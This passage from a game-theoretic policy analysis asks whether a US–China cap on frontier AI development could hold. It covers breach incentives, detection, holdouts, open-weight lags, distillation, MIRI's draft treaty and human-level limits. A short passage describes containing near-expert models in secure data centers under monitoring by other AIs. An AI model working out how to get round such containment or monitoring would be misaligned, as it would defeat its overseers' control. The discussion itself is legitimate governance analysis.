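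The jump might be smaller because, as Tadepalli points out, researchers need experiments to learn which ideas work. If a pause prohibited those experiments, researchers would restart with many untested ideas and would have to use some of their accumulated computing power to sort through them.

Some methods also help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Researchers limited to small runs could easily discard such a method. If they kept it, they might not know how much it would help at full scale, which would make the first large run after a pause less predictable.

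Davidson expects this dependence on scale to slow AI-driven progress only slightly, because companies probably retest their methods every few months as their training runs grow. That reasoning does not apply to a strict pause, which would stop the larger runs.

The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is a mildly reassuring precedent. Ho and colleagues find that the pace of frontier progress roughly doubled that year, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. An important new method sped up progress over many months, not overnight. But developers were already training and releasing models continuously, so they had no multiyear stock of unused chips and methods to start using all at once.

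Companies would also have less experience with stronger models. They learn from customers which failures matter and which abilities are useful, and during a pause they could learn this only about the models the cap permits. Their first models above the cap might be less useful in business than expected from their test scores. This is less reassuring about cyberattacks or automated AI research, because a laboratory can test those abilities without customers.

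A cap could reduce its own overhang by discouraging investment. Gan treats the growth of computing power as fixed but acknowledges that restrictions could change the incentive to invest. The surge in 2023 suggests that demand for chips responds to new models. If investors expected no stronger models for years, they would probably buy fewer chips, though still some to serve more customers with existing models. If a pause slowed the growth of computing power to one doubling a year, the end of a long enough cap would move to about month 34 in the simplified model.

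Data center construction would slow only if investors believed the cap would last. If they expected it to collapse, each company would have reason to keep building to be ready, and the growing overhang of computing power would make a collapse more likely.

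## How much must rivals care about the future?

In the running example, a party gains 0.7 by breaching the cap. If the breach starts a lasting race, that party then loses 1.5 (C minus R) in every later year. Whether the losses outweigh the gain depends on how much the party cares about later years. Economists describe this with a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff's value for each year of delay. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1.0 is worth 0.9 today if it arrives next year and 0.81 if it arrives the year after.

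### Why repetition can sustain restraint

Suppose two rivals decide every year whether to keep the cap, and the four payoffs are what each earns in a year. Each keeps the cap as long as the other always has, and races forever after a breach. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. A party that never breaches gets

C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ).

A party that breaches gets T once and R in every later year, which is worth

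T + δR / (1 − δ).

Keeping the cap is at least as good as breaching if

δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R) = 0.7 / 2.2 = 0.32.

A rival does better by keeping the cap when δ = 0.5 (5.0, against 4.2 for breaching it), but does better by breaching it when δ = 0.2 (3.5, against 3.1 for keeping it). The threat to race is credible because R is greater than S.

A government would fail the test only if it valued next year at less than a third of this year. However, both sides would gain by returning to the cap after a breach, so a government that breached it might expect forgiveness. If the race lasted only one year, δ would have to be at least 0.47 to pass.

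The "period" in this calculation is the time a breach goes unanswered. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) derives a condition that combines discounting with the delay before the other side can detect a breach and respond to it. If the yearly discount factor is δ and the delay is D years, the effective discount factor is δ^D.

The relationship may also end for other reasons, such as a war or a change of government, after which nobody rewards past restraint or punishes past breaches. If the chance of this is h each year, the condition becomes

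[δ(1 − h)]^D ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

| Yearly δ | Yearly chance of an end | Effective δ with a one-year delay | Effective δ with a three-year delay | Longest delay the cap can survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 22 years |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.86 | 0.63 | 7.3 years |
| 0.95 | 30% | 0.67 | 0.29 | 2.8 years |
| 0.80 | 30% | 0.56 | 0.18 | 2.0 years |

Ordinary impatience does little harm here. An unstable relationship and slow detection do much more, especially together.

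### What people do in repeated dilemmas

Experiments support the theory, with an important qualification. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma. In most of the experiments, a random draw after each round decided whether their game continued, so the chance of another round acted as δ. Subjects played several of these games, which let them learn.

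The table shows how many subjects cooperated in the first round of a game. The basic threshold is the one derived above. The stricter threshold is met when cooperation is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to follow grim trigger or to defect every time.

| Value of δ | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the basic threshold | 34% | 14% | 17% |
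| Above the basic threshold | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Below the stricter threshold | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Above the stricter threshold | 54% | 56% | 63% |

With experience, people mostly stopped cooperating where cooperation could not last. About half still defected where it could, so rivals won't necessarily keep a cap just because they could.

The stricter threshold depends on what a party loses if it keeps the cap and its rival doesn't. In this report's notation, it is (T − C + R − S)/(T − S), or 0.42 in the running example. A party with δ = 0.35 would keep the cap only if it were at least 79% confident that its rival was following grim trigger. At δ = 0.5 it would need 33% confidence, and at δ = 0.8 only 7%. Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which the parties need less confidence in each other as they become more patient.

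Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates of cooperation only where conditions were very favorable to it. Subjects were 12 percentage points more likely to begin by cooperating if their previous partner had done so. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, subjects played against a robot instead of a person, and first-round cooperation rose from 9.5% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7. Cooperation between human pairs responded much less to δ, probably in part because the players were uncertain about each other.

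The US and China won't get 15 practice games, so the first column of the table may be the best guide to how they would behave. In that column, the difference between favorable and unfavorable conditions is modest. The players also saw each other's choices perfectly, and no single defection could end the game in the defector's favor, conditions that may not hold for an AI cap.

### When a breakout ends the game

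The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere fits the repeated game well, since one extra test would not have decided the Cold War. Fearon calls the treaty straightforwardly self-enforcing, because either superpower could easily tell if the other had resumed testing and respond by resuming its own.

A successful AI breakout might decide the contest. In Gan's model, a breakout is final if the other side fails to answer it in time, so the other side can't punish it in a later year. Deterrence therefore depends on a, the chance that the other side detects a breach in time and responds. As in the monitoring model, a must be at least 0.32.

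This is the same ratio as in the repeated game, (T − C) / (T − R), but it means something different here because the breacher may never face a race. In the repeated game, a breach is certain to lead to a race, and δ measures how much that matters to the breacher.

Patience therefore can't replace detection. To see this, put both ideas in one model. A breach brings T for a year, after which the other side either responds with a lasting race or has lost its chance, leaving the breacher with T forever. The condition is then

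a × δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

Even a government that cared about the distant future as much as the present would keep the cap only if it faced at least a 32% chance of a timely response to a breach. With a discount factor of δ = 0.6, the chance would have to be at least 53%, and at δ = 0.3 no level of detection would be enough. Gan also notes that discounting would raise the monitoring needed, because late detection would hurt the breacher less.

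Patience can even make a decisive breach more attractive. Suppose a breach is certain to succeed and raises a country's payoff by 0.7 a year forever, but sanctions lower its payoff by 3.0 once, at the start. The gains are worth 1.4 in total to a government with a discount factor (δ) of 0.5, which would keep the cap, but 7.0 to a government with δ = 0.9, which would break it.

Abraham and colleagues reach a related result with a model in which AGI can arrive at random in any round and end the game. Their condition for restraint also includes what each country earns from lesser AI systems before then. If those earnings don't depend on the pace of development, the condition reduces to the same ratio, with δ replaced by the chance that AGI does not arrive before the other side responds. With the earlier payoffs of 7 for accelerating alone, 6 for mutual restraint and 5 for a race, restraint can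 hold if AGI has less than a 50% chance of arriving in each round.

If AGI is very unlikely in any one round, what countries earn before it arrives matters most. Restraint can then last if countries earn more from it than from racing, but companies may well expect racing to earn more. In the model, AGI is also equally likely to arrive whether or not countries hurry, so restraint makes AGI safer without delaying it.

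Fearon describes a similar problem in civil wars. A faction that gains power can use it to eliminate its opponents or weaken them permanently, so a threat to retaliate later does little to protect a power-sharing deal.

### When a later breach would pay more

A country may keep a cap because it is waiting for a better moment to break it. Suppose the parties hold monitoring at the minimum needed to deter a breach on the first day of Gan's pause. As computing power accumulates, a secret project needs less time to catch up, so it becomes more likely to succeed.

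| Start of the breach | Chance of success | Expected payoff to the follower |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 68% | 2.50 |
| After one year | 76% | 2.67 |
| After two years | 83% | 2.83 |

A follower that intended to cheat would comply for two years, so its clean record would not reveal its intentions. But if it thought the leader had more than a 15% chance of breaking out successfully in the meantime, it would do better to breach at once. A rumor could therefore start a sudden race between two rivals that were each waiting to cheat.

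The prize for a successful breach, T, may also grow as a rising ceiling brings both sides closer to a decisive capability, while C may hardly change. A breach is then worthwhile at a lower chance of success, so deterring it takes better detection.

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley tested how people behave when they expect their position to weaken. Players repeatedly divided a resource, and rejecting an offer started a costly lottery for the whole resource, which represented war. One player's chance of winning the lottery changed during the game. Conflict was more likely when the game was more likely to continue, especially once players had some experience. A declining player that cares about the future has more reason to fight while it is still strong.

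The experiment tested bargaining, not secret development, but a government that expected to grow steadily weaker under a cap would have a similar reason to break the cap early. That reason would be stronger the further ahead the government looked.

### Fixed end dates

Rivals appear unable to keep a cap with a known last year. In that year, neither side has any future cooperation to lose, so both breach. Since both know this in advance, restraint in the year before can't secure restraint in the last year, so they breach then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year. This reasoning is called backward induction, and it implies that racing in every round is the only equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds.

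People do not follow this logic strictly. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) found that a game's setup significantly affects how much people cooperate at the start, although backward induction predicts no cooperation in any version. But cooperation typically collapses near the end. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) found less cooperation in games with a known end than in games of the same expected length without one. Fearon gives the last-period problem little weight because a small change, such as uncertainty about the final date, can remove it.

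Gan's pause has a fixed end after 36 months, but its last months are safer than backward induction implies, because a secret project needs time to overtake the leader. From about month 31.8, at most 4.2 months remain, so the leader would restart on schedule before the follower caught up. A pause of less than 12 months would protect Gan's leader in this way from the first day, even if the leader never noticed the breach. The follower could still narrow the gap, so cheating might be worthwhile even without overtaking the leader.

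The middle of a long pause is more dangerous. At Gan's main price for monitoring, the parties stop paying for enough of it at month 18.9, almost 13 months before the restart date begins to protect the leader. Both parties could foresee this, so backward induction might start from that month.

Gan does not model that possibility. The cap is worth 2.5 at every review in the game, as though each side expected it to last until the planned end. If the expected collapse halved the gain from the cap, from 1.5 to 0.75, deterring a breach on the first day would take a 66% chance of timely detection, or 0.090 findings a month. The parties would pay for no more than 0.028, so a cap that looked safe for a year and a half could fail immediately.

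### Whose future counts?

The people who decide whether to breach have shorter horizons than their countries do. Suppose every American presidential election brings a 50% chance that the next administration will abandon the cap. That is about 16% a year, which lowers a δ of 0.95 to 0.80. This is still far above 0.32, so elections alone would not ruin a cap in the repeated game.

A president may care less about what happens after leaving office, but elections can also encourage restraint. Conconi and Sahuguet, in *Policymakers' Horizon and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, show that leaders who can be re-elected may find it easier to cooperate than leaders who stay in office forever. Their related working paper, *Re-election Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, finds that fully efficient cooperation lasts only if leaders can be re-elected. A second-term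 American president lacks that incentive, and a first-term president's would be weak if voters never learned of a secret breach or if they rewarded the president for winning the AI race.

Short terms in office may make leaders more eager to sign agreements. Harstad and Kessler's *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties* models politicians who want sustainable environmental policies in the future but are tempted to consume more while in office. In the model, more countries sign treaties than if politicians had consistent preferences over time, particularly where politics is unstable and polarized. An AI cap could appeal to a president who wanted to restrain a successor, but it would last only if the successor also preferred to keep it.

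An autocrat with no term limit, such as Xi Jinping, can expect to still be in office when a rival retaliates, which makes small breaches less attractive. But such a leader could expect to enjoy the rewards of a decisive breakout for longer, so it is unclear whether a cap would be safer with autocrats than with elected leaders.

A company's δ may depend more on its chance of surviving the next year than on its investors' impatience. If investors want a 10% annual return, δ is about 0.9. If the company also has a 70% chance of running out of money within a year, its effective δ falls to 0.27, too low for it to keep the cap in the running example. It might also need a better model to raise more money, which would make breaching the cap even more tempting.

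Some people may expect AI to extend their own lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best course in many cases is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

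Age could matter because it affects the chance of dying during a delay. Suppose building superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and waiting a year would lower this to 18%. Someone with a 1% chance of dying during that year would have an 81% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 80% if the launch happened now. For someone with a 5% chance of dying, waiting would reduce the chance of survival to 78%. If both cared only about living to benefit from superintelligence, only the first would wait.

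A leader who reasoned this way would also risk the lives of everyone else, including people who might never share the benefits. Häggström, who is 58, worries in *full speed ahead* that an AI catastrophe could kill him before he turns 65, and he calls the case for acceleration abhorrent. So concern for one's own survival can support a cap as well as undermine it. Nobody has shown that hopes of a longer life influence government policy on AI.

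### A long future makes the terms harder to settle

Before rivals can keep a cap, they have to agree on one. Fearon models this bargaining as a contest in which each side holds out for its preferred deal, and both are worse off without an agreement until one gives in. The more they value the future, the easier an agreement is to enforce, but the more each gains from better terms. A patient party also seems to lose less by waiting.

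In one of Fearon's examples, each side values its preferred terms 20% more than the other side's terms, and both discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they take an average of one year to agree. At a 5% discount rate, the same formula gives an average of two years. Fearon allows only two possible deals, though, and some models that permit compromise offers predict immediate agreement instead.

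The early Cold War offers some support. In 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not sustain the arms race indefinitely, and that America's greater military potential was a source of bargaining power it should not give up for little in return. Later, after satellites had made monitoring easier, the main obstacles to SALT I were disagreements over which missiles to count and what limits to set on each side.

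The US and China would probably argue over whether an AI cap preserves the American lead. If both governments expected the cap to last for decades, China would have more reason to refuse terms that kept it permanently behind, and the US would have more reason to insist on its lead. AI could advance a long way while they argued.

A shorter agreement would be easier to negotiate because less would depend on its terms. China, for instance, would have less reason to hold out for better terms on a one-year cap than on one meant to last until 2040. But a one-year cap would also give both governments less incentive to comply, unless they expected to renew it.

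## How many parties, holdouts and open models can a cap survive?

The US and China are the countries most able to break a cap, but each has several companies near the frontier, and other countries could also build advanced AI. Each additional party makes it less likely that all will comply. If each has a 95% chance of complying in any year, independently of the others, the chance that all comply that year is about 90% with two parties but only 60% with ten.

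| Parties | All comply, if each is 95% reliable | All comply, if each is 99% reliable | Years between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 98% | 10 |
| 3 | 86% | 97% | 7 |
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 1.6 |

The last column assumes that everyone complies and that monitoring has a 5% chance each year of raising a false alarm about each party, as in the earlier example. The compliance figures would be better if the parties' decisions were linked, for instance because one frightening accident made them all more cautious.

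A party also has to trust that all the others will comply. In ikaxas's assurance game, a party that saw a 12% risk of catastrophe had to be 81% confident that its rival would comply. If a breach by any party is as harmful as a breach by that single rival, the party could accept three rivals that were each 95% likely to comply, but not quite four. If it saw a 20% risk, it could accept 15.

### Who did it, and who will respond?

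With only two parties, each knows whom to suspect of breaking the cap. With ten, investigators might trace a cyberattack to a model above the cap without learning who trained it. Punishing the wrong party would weaken everyone's reason to comply.

Resuming development also becomes a less targeted response to cheating as the number of parties grows. If one of ten parties cheats and another responds by racing, the other eight lose the cap too, even though they complied. They would prefer a response aimed at the cheater, such as sanctions or sabotage, but each would want someone else to bear the burden.

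Suppose such a response takes 0.5 from the responder's payoff and restores the cap for everyone. In the running example, restoring the cap adds 1.9 to the payoff of each party that complied (C minus S), so a lone rival would respond. If nine parties could respond and none had a special duty to, they would face a volunteer's dilemma. In its symmetric equilibrium, each party responds with a probability of 15%, and 22% of the time nobody does.

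In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts distinguish this kind of punishment, where each punisher bears the burden itself, from punishment by an institution with its own budget. They report that in models where successful strategies spread, an institution does best by rewarding compliance at first and switching to punishment once enough parties comply. A shared fund would reduce the temptation to leave punishment to others, but without an outside enforcer, no one could make states pay into it.

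### Why environmental treaties stay small or shallow

In his work on self-enforcing pollution treaties, Barrett found that they can keep many members only where full cooperation would gain them little. A chapter published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, works through one of his models with ten identical countries that share a polluted environment. Each country benefits from the total cleanup, Q, but pays for its own share, q. Its net benefit is

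bQ − kq²/2,

where b measures the benefit of cleanup and k its cost. A country acting alone cleans up b/k. The members of a treaty choose what is best for them jointly, so if there are s of them, each cleans up s times as much. The table uses b = 10 and k = 0.25.

| Members | Cleanup by each member | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
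| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A treaty with three members is stable. A fourth country would earn 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, so it stays out. The treaty therefore achieves only 12% of what full cooperation would add. If all ten joined, one could raise its payoff from 20,000 to 32,600 by leaving, because the other nine would reduce their cleanup only from 400 to 360 each.

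The limit of three doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. What a member gains by staying instead of leaving works out as

−(b²/2k)(s − 1)(s − 3),

which is positive with two members, zero with three and negative with any larger number. Other assumptions about costs and benefits give different limits, but large treaties face the same difficulty. When many countries share a problem, the departure of one hurts the rest only slightly, so they have no reason to respond with much force. Barrett reached the same pessimistic conclusion with a second model, in which countries interact repeatedly and can make only threats that they wouldn't later agree to drop.

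### Does AI escape Barrett's limit?

In this version of Barrett's model, every country joins when there are only two or three. If only the US and China can break a cap in the next few years, the model's limit on how many countries will join doesn't keep either out.

A cap also differs from a cleanup because a single capable developer can ruin it. Nine countries can usefully reduce pollution without the tenth, but holding back is no use if the tenth builds a superintelligence. In the running example, the nine would rather race (R = 1.0) than hold back while the tenth races (S = 0.6). A country that openly refused to join would therefore end up in a race worth 1.0 to it instead of a cap worth 2.5. The parties could make this explicit by agreeing that the cap takes effect only once every capable developer has signed.

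A much weaker country could still refuse to join, since the others wouldn't abandon a useful cap over a developer that was years behind. So their threat to abandon it is most believable against the countries that could do the most damage. The threat wouldn't deter a country that signs and then cheats in secret.

The risk of catastrophe also helps a cap survive. In Barrett's model, countries always gain by cleaning up less than the treaty requires, whereas a state that thinks superintelligence is dangerous enough doesn't want to build it even if everyone else holds back. In ikaxas's model, the level of risk needed for this doesn't depend on the number of parties. But a larger group is more likely to include a government that sees too little risk. If each government independently has a one in five chance of doing so, the chance that all of them see enough risk is 64% with two governments and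 only 11% with ten.

An AI cap is harder to sustain than a climate treaty in one respect. A country that stays out of a climate treaty mostly saves money, but as Han and colleagues point out, the winner of an AI race gains an advantage over everyone else. An AI cap therefore seems likely to escape Barrett's limit only while two or three states matter and all of them fear a catastrophe. A cap that needed ten willing governments would be much less likely to survive.

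### Turning many companies into one party

Many countries forbid companies from making agreements that work as cartels, but a government can impose the same limit on every company in its territory. If the law works, foreign rivals have to worry about one government instead of five companies.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives two American precedents. Congress passed a law in 1998 to make companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. After the US ratified the Montreal Protocol, Congress also amended the Clean Air Act to ban substances that damage the ozone layer.

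Suppose the US and China have five leading developers each. If each developer is 95% likely to comply, there is a 60% chance that all ten do. If inspections and heavy penalties make each one 99.5% likely to comply, that chance rises to 95%. The two governments could still break their word. If each is 95% likely to keep it, the chance that everyone complies falls to 86%.

This works only if governments enforce the law against their own companies. A government that wanted to cheat could ignore a company's violation and later blame the company. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted removes this excuse by requiring each state to prevent forbidden development anywhere in its jurisdiction. One reckless company could then put its government in breach, so governments would have a strong reason to watch their companies closely.

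### When a holdout matters

A holdout is a capable developer or state that hasn't joined the cap. It is a threat if it can pass the cap before the parties respond or the cap ends. Whether it can depends on how far below the cap it is, how fast its own research moves, and how fast it learns from the leaders. The table applies the catch-up formula to three invented holdouts after the leaders stop.

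| Gap, in months of the leaders' progress | Own research speed, compared with the leaders' pace | Months to reach the cap, closing 13% of the gap a month by learning | Closing 6.5% a month | Learning nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 12 | 17 | 30 |
| 12 | 10% | 22 | 33 | 120 |
| 24 | 5% | 32 | 53 | 480 |

Learning makes the biggest difference for the weakest holdout, which needs less than three years if it learns quickly and 40 years if it learns nothing. The leaders could therefore delay a distant holdout a great deal by keeping their methods secret, but they would delay a close one much less. Secrecy also makes it harder for the leaders to show each other that they are complying.

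Scher and colleagues think that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pact between the US and China that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next country reached the frontier. That is similar to the 22 and 32 months in the table, although the speeds there are only illustrative. So two countries could start a short cap without the rest of the world, but they could not sustain one for decades.

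### How far behind are the followers?

An open-weight model has public trained parameters, so anyone can run and modify it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared such models with publicly available proprietary ones. On December 3, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, meaning that a proprietary model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its weights were released a month before, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

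Other estimates are mostly longer:

- Epoch AI found in spring 2026 that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.
- Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, open or closed, trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four months to 14.
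- CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.
- On cyber skills, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives the lag in the title, while Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

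If catch-up time is twice the lag, as in Gan's main scenario, an eight-month lag gives the leader 16 months and a three-month lag gives six. Gan's parties need at least 6.89 months, so with Raschka's three-month lag they couldn't support a cap even on the first day.

The gap is probably longer than three months, because a developer can raise its test scores by copying a stronger model's answers without becoming as good at research. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If American companies' private models are further ahead of their public ones than Chinese companies' are, the gap is wider than public releases suggest.

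### What the dispute over distillation means for a cap

This kind of copying is called distillation. A developer trains one model on a stronger model's answers to questions or demonstrations of tasks. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found that the practice had spread from universities into mainstream industry (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs*, 2026). In one early project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve an Alibaba model.

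A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation isn't illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

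If Washington is right, that helps a cap, because a follower that depends on copying has little left to copy once the leaders stop. In the earlier catch-up example, the follower got 80% of its progress by learning from the leader. It took 12 months to close a six-month gap, and by then it had slowed to a fifth of its original speed. If it had got only half its progress that way, it would have caught up in about eight months and continued at half its original speed.

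The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Reuters also notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. These limits are reasons to expect a developer that relies heavily on copying to slow down at the frontier, but they don't show how much of China's progress comes from copying. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes borrowing in the other direction too, with prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

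### What open weights change

Publishing a model's weights gives every holdout the same starting point, and nobody can recall the copies. The weakest holdout in the table was 24 months behind. Downloading a model only three months behind the cap cuts the time it needs to reach the cap from 32 months to 17. If it learns nothing more from the leaders, the download cuts that time from 40 years to five.

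To get past the cap, the holdout would have to train a better model than the one it downloaded, and the download doesn't include the chips, staff or experience for that. Working alone at 5% of the leaders' pace, it would need 20 months to make the progress they used to make in one. If an open model worked as a capable researcher and tripled the holdout's research speed, the same progress would take a little under seven months.

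Open weights therefore bring many countries close to a cap while leaving most of them poorly equipped to exceed it. The danger depends on how far the cap lies below the capability level the parties fear. If that level is a year of the leaders' progress above the cap, the holdout needs 20 years to reach it on its own, or nearly seven with the open model's help. If it is only a month of their progress above the cap, the holdout may reach it before the parties decide whether to act.

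A cap also can't recall models that are already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, many of them with open weights. Scher and colleagues accept that people will go on using these models, but would forbid anyone from using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. That limit would prevent large improvements but not the removal of safeguards, which takes far less computation. Semafor describes this removal as the main drawback of open models, since it can expose powerful cyber and biological capabilities.

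The parties would therefore have to restrict the release of weights before the models reached the ceiling. Each strong open model released in the meantime permanently raises the lowest level at which a cap can have any effect.

### Would MIRI's draft treaty bring holdouts in?

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose a coalition led by the US and China that would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips under monitoring. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

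The draft treats outsiders more harshly than most treaties do. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment. If an outsider seemed to be working toward superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then, as a last resort, sabotage its projects or bomb its data centers. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and could still be attacked if it resumed dangerous work.

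The main reward for joining is the right to own and make chips without facing such a response. Membership requires little of a country with no prospect of building superintelligence, beyond accepting inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all countries to follow the US and China, which seems plausible for countries like these. But outsiders would also lose fairly little, because they could still rent monitored chips in member countries. The draft's commentary suggests banning such rentals if necessary, which would strengthen the incentive to join but reduce business for the members' cloud companies.

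Denying chips would matter more to a country that hoped to break out. In the running example, sabotage alone had to stop 54% of breaches to deter them, because a country whose breach failed returned to the cap and received a payoff of 1.9. If a failed holdout also lost access to chips worth 0.9 to it, sabotage would need to stop only 32% of breaches.

The threat works only if the chipmaking countries take part. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. These countries could demand a lot in return for joining, because the coalition would need them more than it needed most other members. Taiwan's status also complicates its membership, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the treaty without signing, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation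 Treaty.

Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, and that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Members that refuse to trade with a holdout also hurt themselves. The draft allows members to act against a violator but doesn't require them to, which could create a volunteer's dilemma in which each waits for another to act. In practice, the US and China would have to do most of the enforcing.

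The incentives to join are weakest for the holdouts that matter most. A country with its own chip industry has less to fear from an export ban, and one with nuclear weapons has less to fear from an airstrike. Scher and colleagues concede that the permanent members of the UN Security Council and other powerful states will join only if the treaty serves their interests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea left and built them despite sanctions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived these four additional nuclear powers, but a ban on superintelligence might not survive if even one country built it.

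These powerful states would also have little say. The US and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, and each could veto its decisions. This avoids much of the trouble with large groups, since two governments would decide and the rest would mostly comply. But a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site would require both governments' consent, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and decide alone whether the evidence justified a response.

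## Would rivals settle on human-level capability as the limit?

Two governments that both wanted a cap would still have to agree on its level, and many levels might suit them both. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) examined this kind of bargaining, in which each side would rather concede something than lose the deal and suspects the same of the other. Neither has an obvious point at which to stop conceding, and they agree once each expects the other to concede no further. Schelling argued that these expectations tend to converge on an outcome that stands out from the alternatives, known as a focal point or Schelling point.

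A retreating army can stop at a river because both sides see it as a natural stopping point. If the army retreated a few miles further, the enemy would have no reason to think it had finished. Similarly, a negotiator who comes down from 60% to 50% can hold there, but one who comes down to 49% looks likely to keep conceding.

Schelling concluded that a limit holds best when it differs in kind from the alternatives. In the Second World War, the armies fighting in Europe did not use poison gas against each other. A rule that allowed some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, while "no gas" raised none. The United States used no nuclear weapons in the Korean War, and Schelling thought a limit on their size would have been much harder to keep.

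Much of Schelling's theory concerns enemies who can communicate only through their actions. The US and China can negotiate, so they could write a detailed definition of the limit into a treaty. Schelling thought focal points probably matter less when people can talk, but still matter. A treaty also can't cover every new system, and when one appears that it doesn't cover, each government has to guess where the other thinks the limit lies.

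### The case for human level

Human-level capability looks like a good candidate for a focal point. Everyone has some idea of what people can do, so a leader could explain the limit in one sentence. This limit is below superintelligence, which worries people most, and it would still let AI do most of the work that people do now.

Plan A, a detailed proposal of this kind, would pause AI development at what the AI Futures Project calls top-expert-dominating AI. As Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A*, models at that level might be similar enough to current ones for current safety methods to mostly work. If those methods failed, precautions too weak for a superintelligence could still contain the models. Staff searches and slow network connections could keep them inside secure data centers, where AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything they did.

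The economy could still grow a lot during the pause. Rodriguez and Cox report that the scenario's economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and that only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, gives 30 to 60% a year as a more likely growth rate. Even that rate would make mutual restraint (C) worth far more than it would be under a cap that froze the economy. But the economic argument supports lower limits too. Kokotajlo thinks AI frozen at today's level would still transform society as much as the internet did, over about 20 years.

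### Which human?

Negotiators would have to decide which humans to use as the standard. A system that matches the average person would be of little use in a laboratory. Google DeepMind researchers have defined expert-level AI as AI that performs at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults across many non-physical tasks. That is more precise, but the 90th percentile is no more obvious a limit than the 85th or the 95th.

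Descriptions of Plan A's limit differ. The LessWrong review describes AI that matches top experts at almost all tasks, while Gan describes AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. No person has done that, so Gan's version of "human level" is close to superintelligence.

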